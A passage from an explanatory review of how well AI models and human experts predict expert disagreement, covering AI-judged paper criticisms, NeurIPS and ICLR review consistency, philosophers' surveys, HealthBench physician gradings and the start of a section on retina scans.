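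Scientists' comments on the AI-written reviews also support this. In 54 of the 260 comments about weaknesses, scientists said the AI reviewer had missed a norm of the field, which was the most common complaint. One was the comment about unpublished material at CERN. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper for basing global projections on statistical models that explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. One scientist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and added that 36% was impressive.

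These comments show that AI reviewers often misjudge how serious a problem is by the standards of a field. They are weaker evidence about whether models can predict disagreement, because the models the scientists commented on wrote reviews and did not have to predict anyone's verdict. Most of the 82 papers also had only one rater, so a comment about what a field considers normal may reflect one scientist's opinion.

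Field standards also can't be equally strong everywhere. Both scientists accepted 743 of the criticisms as correct but disagreed about the significance of 298 of them. If specialists usually shared clear standards for which problems matter, they should have agreed more often. In the blazar case, two specialists disagreed about whether a technical concern deserved any credit. To predict verdicts well, a model would have to account for both the standards and how widely specialists accept them.

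Adding written standards to the prompt may not be enough, because experts can't always describe the criteria they use. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They edited parts of a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, using information about each expert to try to make it reproduce that expert's scores. One version used only the expert's professional background. Others added the expert's description of their own criteria, with or without explanations of example scores.

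Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, more accurate for one and no different for the other. On average, accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Adding both the criteria and the explanations lowered it by about five points compared with using the background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't easily put into words.

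Lin and colleagues' results are also consistent with other explanations. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some descriptions may have been rationalisations. A larger model might also make better use of the same text. The model matched experts least often on innovativeness, need validity and competitive advantage, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a need for outside knowledge or value judgements. But the model did much better on market size, which seems to require outside knowledge too.

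The study also found that when experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper does not state how many scores this covers, but its percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight. Still, if scientists' ratings of significance are similarly unstable, even a complete account of a field's standards would not make them fully predictable.

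### Other explanations for the same errors

The prompt could have led GPT-5.4 to predict too many splits over methods and too few over facts, even if the model knew the field's standards well. It instructed the model to predict a split whenever an opposing argument seemed plausible. Almost any criticism of a method has a plausible defence, such as the paper's limited scope in the PPV case, but a factual claim that the paper clearly contradicts seems much harder to defend.

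Chance may also explain some cases. If only 70% of specialists would accept the concern about PPV, two of them would still agree more often than not, and the model's classification of the question as open would have been correct. Even on significance, where the scientists disagreed most, the published kappa of 0.31 implies that two scientists who chose labels independently at their usual rates would agree roughly 42% of the time. Any large set of predicted splits will therefore include many where two scientists agreed by chance. Similarly, in the blazar case, one of the two scientists may simply have held a minority view.

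GPT-5.4 judged all the criticisms of a paper in a single conversation, so earlier criticisms can also affect how it judges later ones. One collection of human reviews appeared to include comments on a different paper. After identifying the mismatch, GPT-5.4 began dismissing successive criticisms on the grounds that the paper was about a silicon light-emitting diode. It even dismissed criticisms that were about the diode, which the scientists rated correct. On another paper, it rated three similar requests for replication as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while the scientists consistently rated them marginally significant.

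Kim and colleagues call this anchoring. One mistaken impression can cause a series of errors, which could then look like a general weakness in the model. The scientists may have been prone to anchoring too, since they also rated all the criticisms of a paper together.

The style of a criticism might matter as well as its content. One human reviewer answered a question about reproducibility with "no really" and a vague remark about the dataset's size. GPT-5.4 rejected the criticism because it didn't identify a specific missing method or file, but both scientists accepted it. Kim and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 was generally stricter with human-written criticisms. Humans wrote 29 of the 41 criticisms that it wrongly rejected, and AI reviewers wrote 10 of the 13 that it wrongly accepted.

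The study describes these differences as statistically meaningful, but the counts in its other tables suggest that they could easily have arisen by chance. Among the criticisms that both scientists accepted, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 29 of 470 human-written ones (6.2%) and 12 of 273 AI-written ones (4.4%). Among those that both scientists rejected, it wrongly accepted 3 of 11 human-written ones and 10 of 25 AI-written ones.

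Finally, the scientists' guidelines were stricter about correctness than the model's prompt. This difference could explain some of the 13 criticisms that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted, but not the 41 that it wrongly rejected. It may also help explain the blazar case, if one scientist followed the guidelines strictly and the other focused on the broader concern.

### How to tell the explanations apart

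Kim and colleagues do not describe how they chose the 80 sampled cases, which include 50 wrongly predicted agreements and 30 wrongly predicted disagreements. The cases illustrate patterns in the errors, but readers can't tell from them how common those errors are or which of the two kinds is more frequent.

A sample of errors also leaves out the cases where the same reasoning worked. Suppose that on 200 items GPT-5.4 found a fact that answered part of a criticism, predicted agreement, and was right on 150. The scientists would have split on only 25% of these items, compared with 51% of all items, so finding such a fact would be a useful sign of agreement. But to someone who saw only the 50 errors, the model would seem to have relied too much on partial answers.

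To measure the patterns, researchers could classify all 908 criticisms by whether the paper answers part of the criticism and whether the criticism depends on a judgement about methods. They would do this without looking at the scientists' verdicts. They could then compare how often GPT-5.4 predicted a split in each group with how often the scientists split. If GPT-5.4 predicted splits on 60% of the criticisms about methods and the scientists split on 40%, that would confirm that it expects too much disagreement about methods.

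To test whether the instructions cause the errors, researchers could remove the statement that disagreement is common, the requirement to argue the other side, or both. If GPT-5.4 then predicted far fewer splits over methods and became more accurate, the instructions would probably be the cause of many of the errors. Having the model judge each criticism in a new conversation would test for anchoring. Rewriting informal criticisms in precise technical language, without changing what they claim, would show how much style affects its predictions.

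Testing the role of field standards would need more care. A specialist who had not seen the verdicts could write a short guide to their field's norms, and GPT-5.4 could make its predictions with and without it. Some runs should use a guide of the same length from an unrelated field, to check that any improvement comes from the content rather than the extra text. Given Lin and colleagues' results, it would also make sense to try giving GPT-5.4 examples of how specialists in the field had rated other criticisms. If examples helped and written guides did not, that would suggest the relevant standards are hard to put into words.

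These experiments need only new model runs and modest expert help, but they would not show whether two scientists agreed by chance. Testing that would require more specialists to rate the same criticisms. If 60% of specialists accepted the concern about PPV, the chance that ten randomly chosen specialists would all accept it would be less than 1%, so ten acceptances out of ten would be strong evidence of a shared standard. Adding scientists from neighbouring fields would show whether the standard is specific to one specialty or common across science.

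Having ten specialists rate each of the 80 sampled criticisms would take about 100 hours at the original study's pace of 3,868 ratings in 469 hours. It would actually take longer, because many of the specialists would have to read a whole paper to rate only a few criticisms.

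## How well people predict the verdicts of their own colleagues

Kim and colleagues had no human baseline, but studies of peer review, philosophy and medicine can partly substitute for one. People in these studies guessed fairly well how often experts disagree overall, but were much worse at guessing how opinion divides on a particular paper or question.

### How often two committees disagree

The NeurIPS experiments measured how much disagreement there is to predict by having two committees review the same papers. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, ran the first experiment in 2014. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43 (25.9%). Because acceptances were rare, these 43 splits meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

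*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 repeat, in which two committees reviewed 882 papers. They disagreed on 203 (23.0%), and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The real committees therefore disagreed about 35% less often than chance, equivalent to a Scott's pi of 0.35. The scientists' labels on correctness showed similar agreement, with a kappa of 0.28.

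The 23.0% slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Each committee also combined the views of several reviewers, who could discuss the paper, so two reviewers working alone would probably disagree more often. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harsh or generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

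People predicted the overall rate of disagreement well. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes forecast that the committees would split on 25% of papers and Lawrence forecast 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting platform, was around 30%. But a forecaster can get this rate right without knowing which papers the committees will split on.

In the 2021 experiment, area chairs, who recommend a decision after reading the reviews, could also flag a paper as one that could move up or down a category. If splits on flagged papers count as near misses rather than disagreements, the rate of splits falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. So the chairs had flagged roughly 60 of the 203 splits as close calls, without knowing that a second committee existed. The published figures don't include how often the committees agreed on flagged papers, so we can't tell from them how well a flag predicts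 a split.

Some disagreements would have been hard for anyone to foresee. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of disputed papers. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45% and sided with the other in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

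In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated the same kind of disagreement at ICLR, another machine learning conference, without sending any paper to two committees. Huang used 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflected a paper's quality and how much reflected individual reviewers. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and found a disagreement rate of 20–25%, with no robust trend over the years.

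These figures may be too low. When Huang adjusted the simulation to match the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per committee, it predicted splits on 21.9% of papers, compared with the actual 26.6%. One possible reason is that ICLR publishes scores from after the reviewers' discussion, so agreement reached in discussion is counted as agreement about quality. Another is that the simulation leaves out randomness in the chairs' decisions. Adding it raised the prediction to 25.7%. Huang describes the main estimates as exploratory.

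### Authors predicting whether reviewers will accept their papers

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed NeurIPS authors shortly after the 2021 submission deadline. They asked authors to estimate, regardless of their own opinion of its quality, the probability that each paper would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Authors gave 9,907 forecasts, covering 6,278 papers.

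The median forecast was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. Forecasts up to 35% were well calibrated. Above that, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted. Most forecasts were in this range, since fewer than 15% were below 40%. Lowering every forecast would have corrected the average, but it wouldn't have made the high forecasts any better at ranking papers.

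Authors with reviewing experience also predicted poorly. Those whom NeurIPS had invited to serve as area chairs had an average Brier score of 0.33, and those invited as reviewers averaged 0.36. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and repeating the 21% given in the question would have scored about 0.20.

Authors have a stake in the outcome, so these results probably understate how well people can predict verdicts on someone else's work. Some may also have exaggerated their confidence in case a reviewer saw their answers, although Rastogi and colleagues promised confidentiality. The forecasts covered only about a quarter of author-paper pairs, and authors who did not respond may have been better or worse calibrated than those who did.

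Forecasting acceptance is also different from forecasting whether two committees will split. An author who says 70% might mean that 70% of possible committees would accept the paper, in which case two committees would split 42% of the time. Or the author might be 70% sure that every committee would accept it and 30% sure that every committee would reject it, in which case two committees would never split. The survey question doesn't distinguish these beliefs, so nobody can convert its answers into forecasts of disagreement.

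Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of joint papers, without ties, they disagreed on the order 32% of the time. Random rankings would have differed 50% of the time. Co-authors know their papers unusually well, so careless reading is unlikely to be the main cause of this disagreement. But nobody asked them to predict each other's rankings, so we can't tell whether they knew how much they differed.

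Authors rarely expected reviewers to disagree with how they ranked their own papers. When authors ranked two of their papers and gave them different chances of acceptance, they gave the higher-ranked paper the better chance 92.6% of the time. But when reviewers accepted only one of an author's two papers, they chose the one the author had ranked lower 34% of the time.

### Philosophers estimating the views of their profession

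In *What do philosophers believe?*, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers tested how well philosophers estimate their colleagues' views, which is closer to the question of predicting expert disagreement. They first surveyed faculty members, mostly at leading departments, on 30 philosophical questions, and 931 replied. In a second survey, the metasurvey, 216 members of the same target group estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They compared these estimates with the actual answers, leaving out responses such as "undecided".

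The estimates were off by 14.8 percentage points on average. Philosophers outside the target group did slightly worse, with an average error of 16.7 points. An error of 15 points is the difference between a field split evenly and one split 65 to 35.

Individual philosophers estimated their colleagues' views only slightly better than a constant guess would have. On the 21 questions with two main answers, the published figures give an average error of 16.5 points, compared with 17.4 for guessing 50% every time. The philosophers therefore knew little about the size of majorities, although they often knew which side was larger. Averaging everyone's estimates before comparing them with the answers reduced the error to about 10 points, because many individual errors cancelled out.

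Most of the remaining errors were underestimates of the majority view. On 16 of the 30 questions, philosophers correctly expected that view to have significant support but underestimated how much. On three more, they expected a close result when one view had a large majority. They were wrong about which view led on four questions, underestimated a minority view on two, and were within 1.2 points on the other five.

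The last two columns below give the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers would disagree, calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average estimate in one column and the actual share in the other.

| View | Average estimate of support | Actual support | Estimated chance of a split | Actual chance of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 70.5% | 89.9% | 42% | 18% |
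| Scientific realism: successful theories describe the world roughly as it is | 67.0% | 86.6% | 44% | 23% |
| Some statements are true purely because of what they mean | 50.0% | 70.6% | 50% | 42% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | 44% | 50% |
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor | 60.0% | 59.6% | 48% | 48% |

On the trolley problem and scientific realism, philosophers' estimates imply about twice as many splits as would actually occur. GPT-5.4 made a similar error about methods, predicting disagreements where it had missed a standard that the scientists shared. The comparison is loose, because the philosophers estimated the overall share holding each view, while GPT-5.4 predicted verdicts on single criticisms.

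Random guessing could explain part of the bias. If 90% of a group holds a view, an estimate can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so careless answers will pull the average down. But on the trolley problem, the average estimate was 19.5 points too low, and the average error in either direction was 20.8 points. Nearly all the error was in one direction, which suggests that philosophers expected more disagreement than there was. They may also have had little reason to be careful, since there was no prize for accuracy. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they decided against one partly because it might encourage guessing.

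On average, philosophers underestimated how much support their own views had among colleagues by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* reports a different pattern among authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their own expectations correlated at 0.55 to 0.78 with what they thought their peers expected, and those with extreme views tended to think, wrongly, that they were close to the average.

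*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) points out that someone who knows little else about a group can reasonably use their own opinion to predict other people's, treating it as a sample of one. This becomes a problem when they give that sample too much weight.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, also misjudged their colleagues. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found that researchers greatly overestimated how much their peers believed in the usefulness of benchmarks, and underestimated how much they believed in the importance of linguistic structure.

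These surveys all cover broad questions that people in a field have debated for years. A criticism of a particular paper is new to the experts who assess it, so they can't rely on the field's reputation for holding a certain view. But they can read the paper and look for reasons a colleague might object.

### Predicting colleagues one item at a time

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, came closer to testing this ability. They asked 25 dermatologists to judge from photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. For each image, the dermatologists also estimated how other dermatologists' opinions would divide, on an 11-point scale from unanimously benign, through an even split, to unanimously malignant.

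Prelec and colleagues collected these estimates to test a method for finding the right diagnosis. The method selects the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted, which can be correct even when most people choose something else. The main article doesn't score the dermatologists' estimates as forecasts of disagreement. The same is true of their study of 20 art professionals, who judged the prices of 90 artworks and estimated how many other professionals would price each one above $30,000.

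One of their simpler examples shows why people can fail to anticipate disagreement. When one group was asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority. They probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg and could see why others would choose Philadelphia. Someone who doesn't know the relevant fact has no such reason to expect disagreement, and an expert who overlooks a flaw in a paper may be just as surprised by a colleague's objection.

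No published study seems to have asked experts to predict a particular colleague's label on a piece of work and then scored their predictions. Two papers propose ways to collect such data. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) would ask each reviewer for the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would vote to accept a submission. In a design from *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), three reviewers score a submission on five criteria, such as clarity and correctness. Each reviewer then sees one colleague's scores and predicts the other colleague's.

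Applying this design to single criticisms would provide the missing human baseline. After labelling a criticism, each scientist would estimate the probability that the other had labelled it differently, without seeing the other's label. Researchers could then compare the scientists' Brier scores and AUC with those of a model that had read the same paper and criticism. The scientists should also predict their colleague's label, so that researchers can directly compare their accuracy on the ten joint verdicts with the models' accuracy.

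## Why physicians disagree about AI health answers, and how little of it can be predicted

If experts struggle to predict which items their colleagues will disagree on, a statistical model trained on thousands of past disagreements might do better. OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark makes it possible to try this in medicine. AI models answer health questions, and a judge model checks the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the judge, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether answers met the criteria, such as whether an answer made clear that the user should go to hospital.

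These gradings consist of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one of 34 criteria, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) examined where the disagreements came from and tried to predict them.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said "met" 77.0% of the time, and two people labelling at random, each saying "met" that often, would disagree on 35.4%. The physicians disagreed about 36% less often than chance, much like the NeurIPS committees. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, pairs of physicians disagreed at a similar rate, on 24.4% of 911 items. Kappa was higher there, at 0.51, because the physicians used "met" and "not met" about equally often, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

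### Where the variation lies

Variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of numbers among its possible sources. Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variation in these labels was associated with the physician and how much with the criterion. The physician's share would be large if some physicians were much stricter than others on everything, and the criterion's share would be large if nearly all answers met some criteria and few met others.

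| Source | Share of variance in labels | Effect of one standard deviation on the rate of "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | about 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 15.8% | about 17 percentage points |
| Neither | 81.8% | |

Physicians differed little in overall strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Knowing who graded a case would therefore barely help a forecaster here.

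The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement among physicians and differences between cases that they agree on. For example, one answer may plainly meet a criterion that another plainly fails. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement, such as a physician being strict about one case and lenient about another, but their statistical model had no term for the case itself, so it couldn't separate this noise from differences between cases.

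The published figures allow a rough split of the 81.8% between physicians disagreeing about the same case and differences between cases that they agree on. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance within a case is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians' general strictness leaves about 59%. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for roughly 59 points of the 81.8%, and differences between cases account for the other 23.

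Borgohain and Mariathas then measured how much of the variation in whether physicians disagreed was associated with the criterion. They found 3.6% to 6.9%, depending on the statistical model and on how they measured disagreement. The criterion therefore predicts whether an answer will pass better than it predicts whether physicians will disagree about it.

Percentages this small can still reflect useful differences between cases. Suppose half of all cases have a 10% chance of a split and the other half have a 35% chance. The second half would produce more than three times as many splits, but knowing which half a case belongs to would explain only 9% of the variance in outcomes and give a forecaster an AUC of only about 0.68.

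### Attempts to predict the disputes

Borgohain and Mariathas first tried to predict disputes from simple features, including the length of the answer, the number of words in the criterion and how much the criterion called for a value judgement. The AUC was 0.58, slightly better than guessing. Criteria that called for more value judgement produced more disputes, but this feature and the two length measures together explained only about 1% of the variation.

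They also tried text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They used a Google model to convert each conversation, answer and criterion into 3,072 numbers, then trained a classifier on these numbers. Its AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. The average embedding of the disputed cases was almost identical to that of the undisputed ones.

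Embeddings may be poorly suited to this task. Two answers about a child's fever can have almost the same embedding even if only one says when to call a doctor, and that advice may decide whether the answer meets the criterion. The classifier also seems to have failed to use available information. If the rate of disputes varies between criteria as much as the variance figures imply, ranking cases by their criterion alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.6. The classifier's AUC of 0.485 is therefore weak evidence that the text contains nothing useful.

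Medical specialty didn't predict disputes any better. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign each conversation to one of 26 specialties, and no two specialties differed reliably in their rate of disputes. Physicians didn't agree more often within their own specialty either, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

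Answer quality was the study's best predictor of disagreement, with an AUC of 0.689. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians' labels that were "met" and found that disagreement peaked at middling quality. They conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones.

Part of this pattern follows from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. When two physicians split, they add one "met" and one "not met", which pulls the quality score towards 50%, so a score close to 100% is possible only if there were very few splits. Borgohain and Mariathas partly corrected for this by leaving out a case's own labels when calculating its quality score. The share of variation that quality explained then fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, and they warn that some of the built-in relationship may remain.

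The evidence is also stronger for good answers than for bad ones. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of labels were "met". In the lowest quality group (below 50%), they split on 38.5%, well above the average. The AUC of 0.689 does not measure forecasting ability, because a forecaster would not have the physicians' labels in advance. A judge model would have to estimate how close an answer came to meeting the criterion.

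### Missing information and genuine ambiguity

The most useful result concerns the type of uncertainty in a conversation. Through a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations as having no uncertainty, only irreducible uncertainty, or some reducible uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas use "reducible" for uncertainty that more information could remove, because it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and "irreducible" for genuine medical ambiguity that would remain.

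| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the chance that physicians split divided by the chance that they agree. The odds were about 0.39 when information was missing (28.0/72.0) and 0.15 when there was no uncertainty (13.2/86.8), so missing information multiplied the odds by 2.55. Genuine ambiguity had no measurable effect, although the interval allows for a small one. If the dispute rate without uncertainty is 13.2%, the rate for ambiguous cases could be from about 11% to 16%.

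The physicians were grading answers, so they could agree even where medicine has no clear answer. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, and the trials conflict. Two physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and that a good answer should say so. But if a parent writes that a child has a fever and doesn't give the child's age, one physician may imagine a newborn and want an immediate referral, while another may imagine a healthy ten-year-old and find the same referral excessive.

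*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes a similar pattern in cancer care. Two oncologists labelled 50 cases and disagreed on 16, seven because clinical information was missing. One oncologist required details of the patient's general fitness and earlier treatments, while the other accepted the molecular evidence in the file. Both could see what was missing but had different rules for handling it. The study's breakdown covers only the disputed cases, so it doesn't show how often the oncologists agreed despite missing information.

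The HealthBench result is a correlation and has other possible explanations. HealthBench assigns criteria partly by type of conversation, and the analysis of uncertainty did not adjust for the criterion. Whether an answer asked for the right details may be harder to grade than whether it was accurate. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases in the context-seeking group and 19.2% in the hedging group. The consensus process may also have excluded conversations where physicians disagreed about the uncertainty, and genuine ambiguity might cause more disputes in those conversations.

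Deleting information from a conversation would be a better test of cause and effect. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four AI models respond. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the responses. One found that 52% dealt appropriately with the missing information and the other found 70%, so they disagreed on at least nine responses.

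That rate of disagreement can't be attributed to the deletions, because the clinicians did not grade responses to the complete conversations. The deletions were also crude, since by Afrasyab's own assessment 14 of the 33 shortened prompts behind these responses could still be answered. Researchers could measure the effect of deleting information by having the same physicians grade answers to complete and shortened versions of many conversations, using the same criteria.

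Even if missing information causes disputes, it accounts for only 3.4% of the variation in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis. It is still of some use, since the counts in the table imply that ranking cases by whether information was missing would give an AUC of about 0.61, higher than the 0.58 from simple features, though on a smaller set of cases. The missing-information tag describes a whole conversation, but a gap may matter for one criterion and not another, so a predictor that assessed each answer and criterion separately might do better.

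### When a judge hedges because medicine is uncertain

Some judge models may signal uncertainty whenever a medical question lacks a settled answer. These results suggest that users who treat this as a prediction that physicians would disagree will often be misled. A second physician would disagree with the first on about 134 of 1,000 cases with genuine ambiguity, 132 of 1,000 with no uncertainty, and 280 of 1,000 with missing information. Sending the ambiguous cases for a second opinion would therefore be no better than choosing at random between the first two groups.

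GPT-5.4 may have made a similar mistake when it predicted too many disagreements over the methods of scientific papers. In medicine, a better question for the judge is whether the conversation leaves out a fact that would change the grade, and whether physicians would assume different things about it.

Physicians are still more likely to agree than disagree when information is missing. Based on these data alone, a judge should estimate the chance of disagreement at about 28% for those cases and 13% for the others.

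When a model judge gives a 50% chance of "met", physicians may be evenly divided, or they may all agree on a label that the judge can't predict. The NeurIPS authors' forecasts had the same ambiguity. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) shows that entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a predicted set of labels is, adds these two kinds of uncertainty together. Ranking cases by entropy therefore mixes cases that divide experts with cases that the judge predicts poorly. In a controlled test, a leading model judged dice whose bias the researchers knew, and its stated confidence did not indicate how wrong it was.

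Asking more physicians could resolve the judge's uncertainty about a case on which they all agree, but on a case that divides them it would only measure the division more precisely. A user who wants to know whether experts disagree should therefore ask the judge for the probability that they disagree, separately from its confidence in its own grade.

### What language models have and have not tried

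Borgohain and Mariathas did not ask a language model to read a case and predict whether physicians would disagree, which is the main limit on what their results show about judge models. A capable model could compare an answer with the exact wording of a criterion, detect that the child's age is missing and assess whether it matters, so it might succeed where word counts and embeddings failed. On eye scans, where the grading task is more standardised, a trained model has reached a much higher AUC.

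Borgohain and Mariathas describe the limit on agreement between physicians as "largely structural", but their results show only that the features they tried don't explain most of the variation. Some of it may be impossible to predict, because physicians can be inconsistent with themselves. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how large this effect is there.

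Later studies that use the same gradings mostly test whether models can grade answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for matching physicians' labels, while physicians scored 0.672 for matching one another, on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Before testing its judges, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) removed all cases on which physicians had tied. Removing them gives a cleaner standard for grading but excludes most of the cases needed to study disagreement.

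*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' disagreements with how much a model's answers vary. In the study, 25 physicians and 12 models answered 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The models answered each dilemma ten times and usually chose the same option every time. The correlation between a model's variation and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005, effectively zero.

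However, a model's repeated answers are a poor substitute for a forecast. A model might always recommend the same option even if it could predict that 40% of physicians would choose the other. Chandak and colleagues instructed each model to advise a patient as an experienced physician would, not to estimate how other physicians would vote.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied why physicians disagreed. Panels of five emergency physicians rated how urgently people needed care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Some of the cases came from HealthBench. In the 217 cases where the physicians disagreed substantially, the answers of all 12 models were more concentrated than the physicians' ratings. More than half of the pooled answers from three leading models fell on a single level of urgency in 91.2% of these cases. The physicians'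 ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%.

Linzmayer and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain why the ratings differed. An independent emergency physician reviewed 20 of its explanations and rated them 4.75 out of 5 on average. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 both identified the key question as whether the difference was new, but the reviewer would have sent the person to an emergency department, while GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home.

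Many of the other explanations also named a missing fact, such as whether someone with food stuck in their throat could still swallow. This fits the HealthBench finding, although the prompt had suggested looking for a "missing feature". These explanations also show how physicians can agree on what is missing and still disagree on what to do. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded 68 HealthBench conversations that were too vague to grade, so missing information may have caused even more disputes before they selected their cases.

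GPT-5.4 had already been told that the physicians disagreed, so explaining the split was easier than predicting it. Linzmayer and colleagues also took 40 cases on which the physicians had been unanimous and gave GPT-5.4 made-up ratings that made the cases look disputed. It still chose the physicians' unanimous label in 32 of them. This suggests that it can often recognise a clear case despite misleading ratings, but it did not have to say whether the supposed disagreement was plausible.

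Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, trained a model to predict disagreement about chest X-rays rather than written answers. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on X-rays that several radiologists had read. On 300 new images, it predicted an average disagreement rate of 36.0%, and the actual rate was 31.8%. Sharma and colleagues describe the two rates as closely aligned.

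The results for individual findings are less encouraging. Across the nine findings Sharma and colleagues report, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, the model's predictions were off by 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing 31.8% for every finding would have been off by only 2.5 points. Findings with higher predicted rates also did not tend to have higher actual rates. These rates are averages over many images, and the paper gives no AUC, so the model might still be able to rank individual X-rays.

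No published study seems to have given a language model the HealthBench cases and asked for the probability that two physicians would disagree. The physicians' grades already exist, so the experiment would require only running the model. Its forecasts should at least beat the AUC of about 0.61 achieved by knowing only whether a conversation lacks information. Researchers could also check whether the predicted probability of disagreement rises when information is missing but not when the medical question is unsettled.

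## Training a model on doctors' disagreements about eye scans

Models can learn to predict expert disagreement when the task is narrow and they have many past disagreements to learn from. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction with Applications to Healthcare*, which predates language-model judges and used image classifiers on photographs of the retina. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 at predicting whether doctors would give a photograph different grades. By comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas got 0.58 from simple features of written health answers.

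Raghu and colleagues also found that a model predicts disagreement better when it is trained on doctors' disagreements than on their diagnoses. This matters for judge models because developers usually train them to give a single correct answer.

### How doctors grade the photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to vision loss. Doctors grade it from a photograph of the back of the eye on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Patients graded moderate or worse need to see a specialist.

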